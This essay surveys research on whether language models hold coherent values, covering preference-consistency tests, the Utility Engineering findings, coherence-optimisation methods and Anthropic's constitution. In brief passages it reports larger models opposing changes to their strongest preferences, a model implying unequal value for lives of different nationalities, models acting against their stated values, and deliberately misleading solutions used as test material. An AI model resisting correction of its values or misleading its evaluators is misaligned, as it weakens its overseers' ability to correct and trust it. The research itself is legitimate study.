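An agent that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested language models for this in *Incoherent Values?*. They used 100 sets of seven statements, with each set describing versions of one outcome from worst to best. A set might describe a recession, from very deep to very mild. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if better versions won at least as often as worse ones.

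Across 16 model set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5 per cent. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time, but their choices often did not reflect this when they compared each version with something else.

The test is strict, since one changed answer out of 20 can make a model fail a comparison. On a looser measure, which checks whether better versions won more often overall, the models averaged 0.93 out of 1. The models therefore tended to favour better versions, but not reliably in every comparison. This unreliability would matter most to someone using a model to make many close decisions, such as ranking similar grant applications.

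### Whether larger models are more consistent

Ajayi and colleagues tested an earlier claim by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), that models' preferences become more consistent as the models get larger. Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, presented in both orders. The 500 outcomes included an asteroid devastating the Earth and receiving a kayak.

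They then fitted a score to each outcome. Because a model's answers vary, each score is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ, the standard normal distribution function, turns the result into a probability. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 73 per cent of the time. If the fitted scores predict a model's choices well, a single ranking with some noise describes those choices well.

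The fit was better for larger models. Among the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random between each pair would make a quarter of the triples circular. The largest models also chose their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

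*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found few circles, this time in choices between investments. On a scale where 1 means no circles, the models scored from 0.957 to 1.000, with OpenAI's leading models at the top. The models did worst on the requirement that extra options not affect how an agent chooses between the original ones.

These results are compatible with the newer evidence of inconsistency, because it is easy to rank a kayak above an asteroid strike every time but harder to consistently rank people in a car dilemma or slightly different recessions. However, Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with size. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did better than the largest, both with and without time to reason.

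Some results in *Utility Engineering* also suggest that larger models are not more consistent in every way. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. Larger models' choices followed a hyperbolic discount curve more closely. The saver who plans to wait for £100 and then takes £50 discounts the future in this way, so larger models may be more likely to make plans and later abandon them. The experiment did not test for such reversals directly, because one of the two sums was always available immediately.

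Another result resembles Nora's problem. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its answer to a direct question may be that it doesn't value one country's people above another's. Its choices and its direct answers could each be consistent and still contradict each other.

Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences were reversed. We would expect this from the argument for goal preservation, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that the result does not show models actively resisting such changes.

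### Order, wording and action

A model's choice can depend on which option comes first. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They average the results from both orders, so always answering "A" counts as an even split between the two outcomes. Averaging made the fitted scores better at predicting other choices, which supports their interpretation.

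They also repeated the questions to GPT-4o and a smaller version in seven languages, with typing errors and with different labels, and the scores changed little. But Chawla and colleagues cite several studies in which the order or wording of a question changed models' judgments. An average across wordings can also be stable when individual answers are not, so a person who asks once, in her own words, may get an answer that the average would not predict.

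*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes research in which different models stated almost identical values, agreeing far more than people do, but often acted in ways that didn't match them. A model's answers to a questionnaire could therefore be very consistent without showing how it would act.

### Consistency without effort

An agent can give consistent answers without trying to be consistent. A price list, for example, never ranks three items in a circle, without any conflict having been resolved. Larger models may be more consistent because they understand the questions better or have learned more regular patterns from the same text. Neither would involve a model noticing a contradiction in its values and trying to remove it.

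The models had little chance to make their values more consistent during the experiments, because they answered each question separately and could not compare their answers. Ordinary conversation also does not change the underlying network, so a model that resolved a contradiction in one conversation would start the next without that resolution, unless it had notes to read or the developer had trained it on the result.

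The closest evidence comes from models that can reason at length before answering. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model passed in Ajayi and colleagues' test.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

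Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models a great deal, made little difference to two others, and made GLM-4.5 worse. Even where it helped, each model reasoned about one comparison at a time and had no list of its earlier choices to reconcile. Worsnip's claim that people tend to give up conflicting attitudes once they are fully aware of them therefore remains untested in these models.

### Making the answers fit together

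It is possible to show a model its other answers and have it revise them. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, study methods of this kind, which can make models more accurate without anyone supplying the right answers. They define the coherence of a set of answers as how probable the whole set is according to a model that has already learned from a large body of text:

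coherence = log₂ P(*a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₂ given *a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₃ given *a*₁ and *a*₂) + …

In one example, a model answers one question about sauce for burgers and another about sauce for chips. It gives mustard a 35 per cent chance on burgers, ketchup a 35 per cent chance on chips, and mayonnaise a 30 per cent chance on each. But people who put mayonnaise on one always put it on the other, so mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30 per cent, while mustard on burgers with ketchup on chips has only 17.5 per cent. The most coherent pair of answers is therefore mayonnaise for both, although mayonnaise is not the most likely answer to either question.

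When there are many questions, there are too many combinations of answers to check. The method instead picks a question at random, discards the answer, and has the model answer again while seeing all its other answers. It repeats this many times. Qiu and colleagues show that a debate between two copies of a model, each revising its argument in response to the other, is a version of the same procedure.

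They describe reflective equilibrium as a possible end state of this process. Unlike the simulated agent in the formal model, a language model doesn't need a fixed list of sentences and logical links, because it has learned from text which statements tend to go together. It also has no separate stage for choosing principles, though its answers can include them.

In the main experiment, a small model from Meta answered 100 school mathematics problems and revised its answers over 40 rounds. Over 100 runs with the best setting, its average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9 per cent, so the model often lost some of its gains by continuing. On problems outside the set, accuracy rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent. In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern that was coherent but inaccurate. The researchers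 reduced this by having the model draw half of its new answers from its original state.

In another experiment, a very small model judged mathematical solutions by GPT-5, some honest and some deliberately misleading. When it rated each solution separately, it gave the misleading ones higher scores. But when the researchers measured how well solutions to related problems supported one another, the honest ones scored higher.

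### Coherent falsehood

A conspiracy theory can also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues answer that the model has already learned a great deal from text when the process begins, and that most conspiracy theories fit badly with the rest of what it has learned. They add that false ideologies tend to conflict with new observations and ideas, as the defence of slavery did with the idea of universal human rights.

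This answer works well for mathematics, where a wrong solution will usually conflict with something the model already knows, but it is weaker for values. A slaveholder who accepts universal rights can resolve the contradiction by rejecting either slavery or the rights. If a model keeps the rights, that is because of the text it learned from, and the same method might lead a model trained on pro-slavery writing to reject them. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether a model's prior knowledge is enough to determine a single best equilibrium.

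They also prove that, among methods of a certain type, starting from the model that best matches the source of the right answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. This result is hard to apply to Nora's problem, because people disagree about what the right answers are and whether there are any. Qiu and colleagues suggest that developers could start from a model already trained to have good values. The process would then favour answers that fit those values, but developers would still have to choose them.

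### Values that a model can endorse

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a document it calls a constitution. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy 2025) compares reflective equilibrium to an earlier form of this training, in which the model criticised its own answers in the light of written principles and revised them. The principles stayed fixed, however, and Brophy recommends making them open to revision too, as they are in reflective equilibrium.

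In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes that Claude will reach a kind of reflective equilibrium, in which it endorses its core values after careful thought. The company also wants to know where Claude disagrees, and expects to revise the document. But it sensibly does not treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that the values are right, because training on the document helps to produce that agreement.

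The constitution also sets a limit on what reflection may change. Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine human oversight, even if Claude is unconvinced by the reasons for this. An idealised adviser would have no such limit. The limit protects people if Claude's reflection goes wrong, but it also means Claude might find a conflict between its values and its instructions that it can't resolve until Anthropic agrees to a change.

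A model that endorses a value in conversation may still not act on it elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) studied how far training carries over to new situations, using older Claude models. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on that test but not in separate audits.

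The training on advice succeeded, which is some evidence that a model can learn a value broad enough to cover both what it recommends and what it does. This claim is weaker than Ngo's hypothesis, which also requires the model to treat its older values as special cases of the broad one. Such broad learning may not be typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for an Anthropic research team that training meant to give models good values often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model trained to give Nora careful advice about fairness might therefore still favour some children over others when a hospital asks it to draw up a waiting list.
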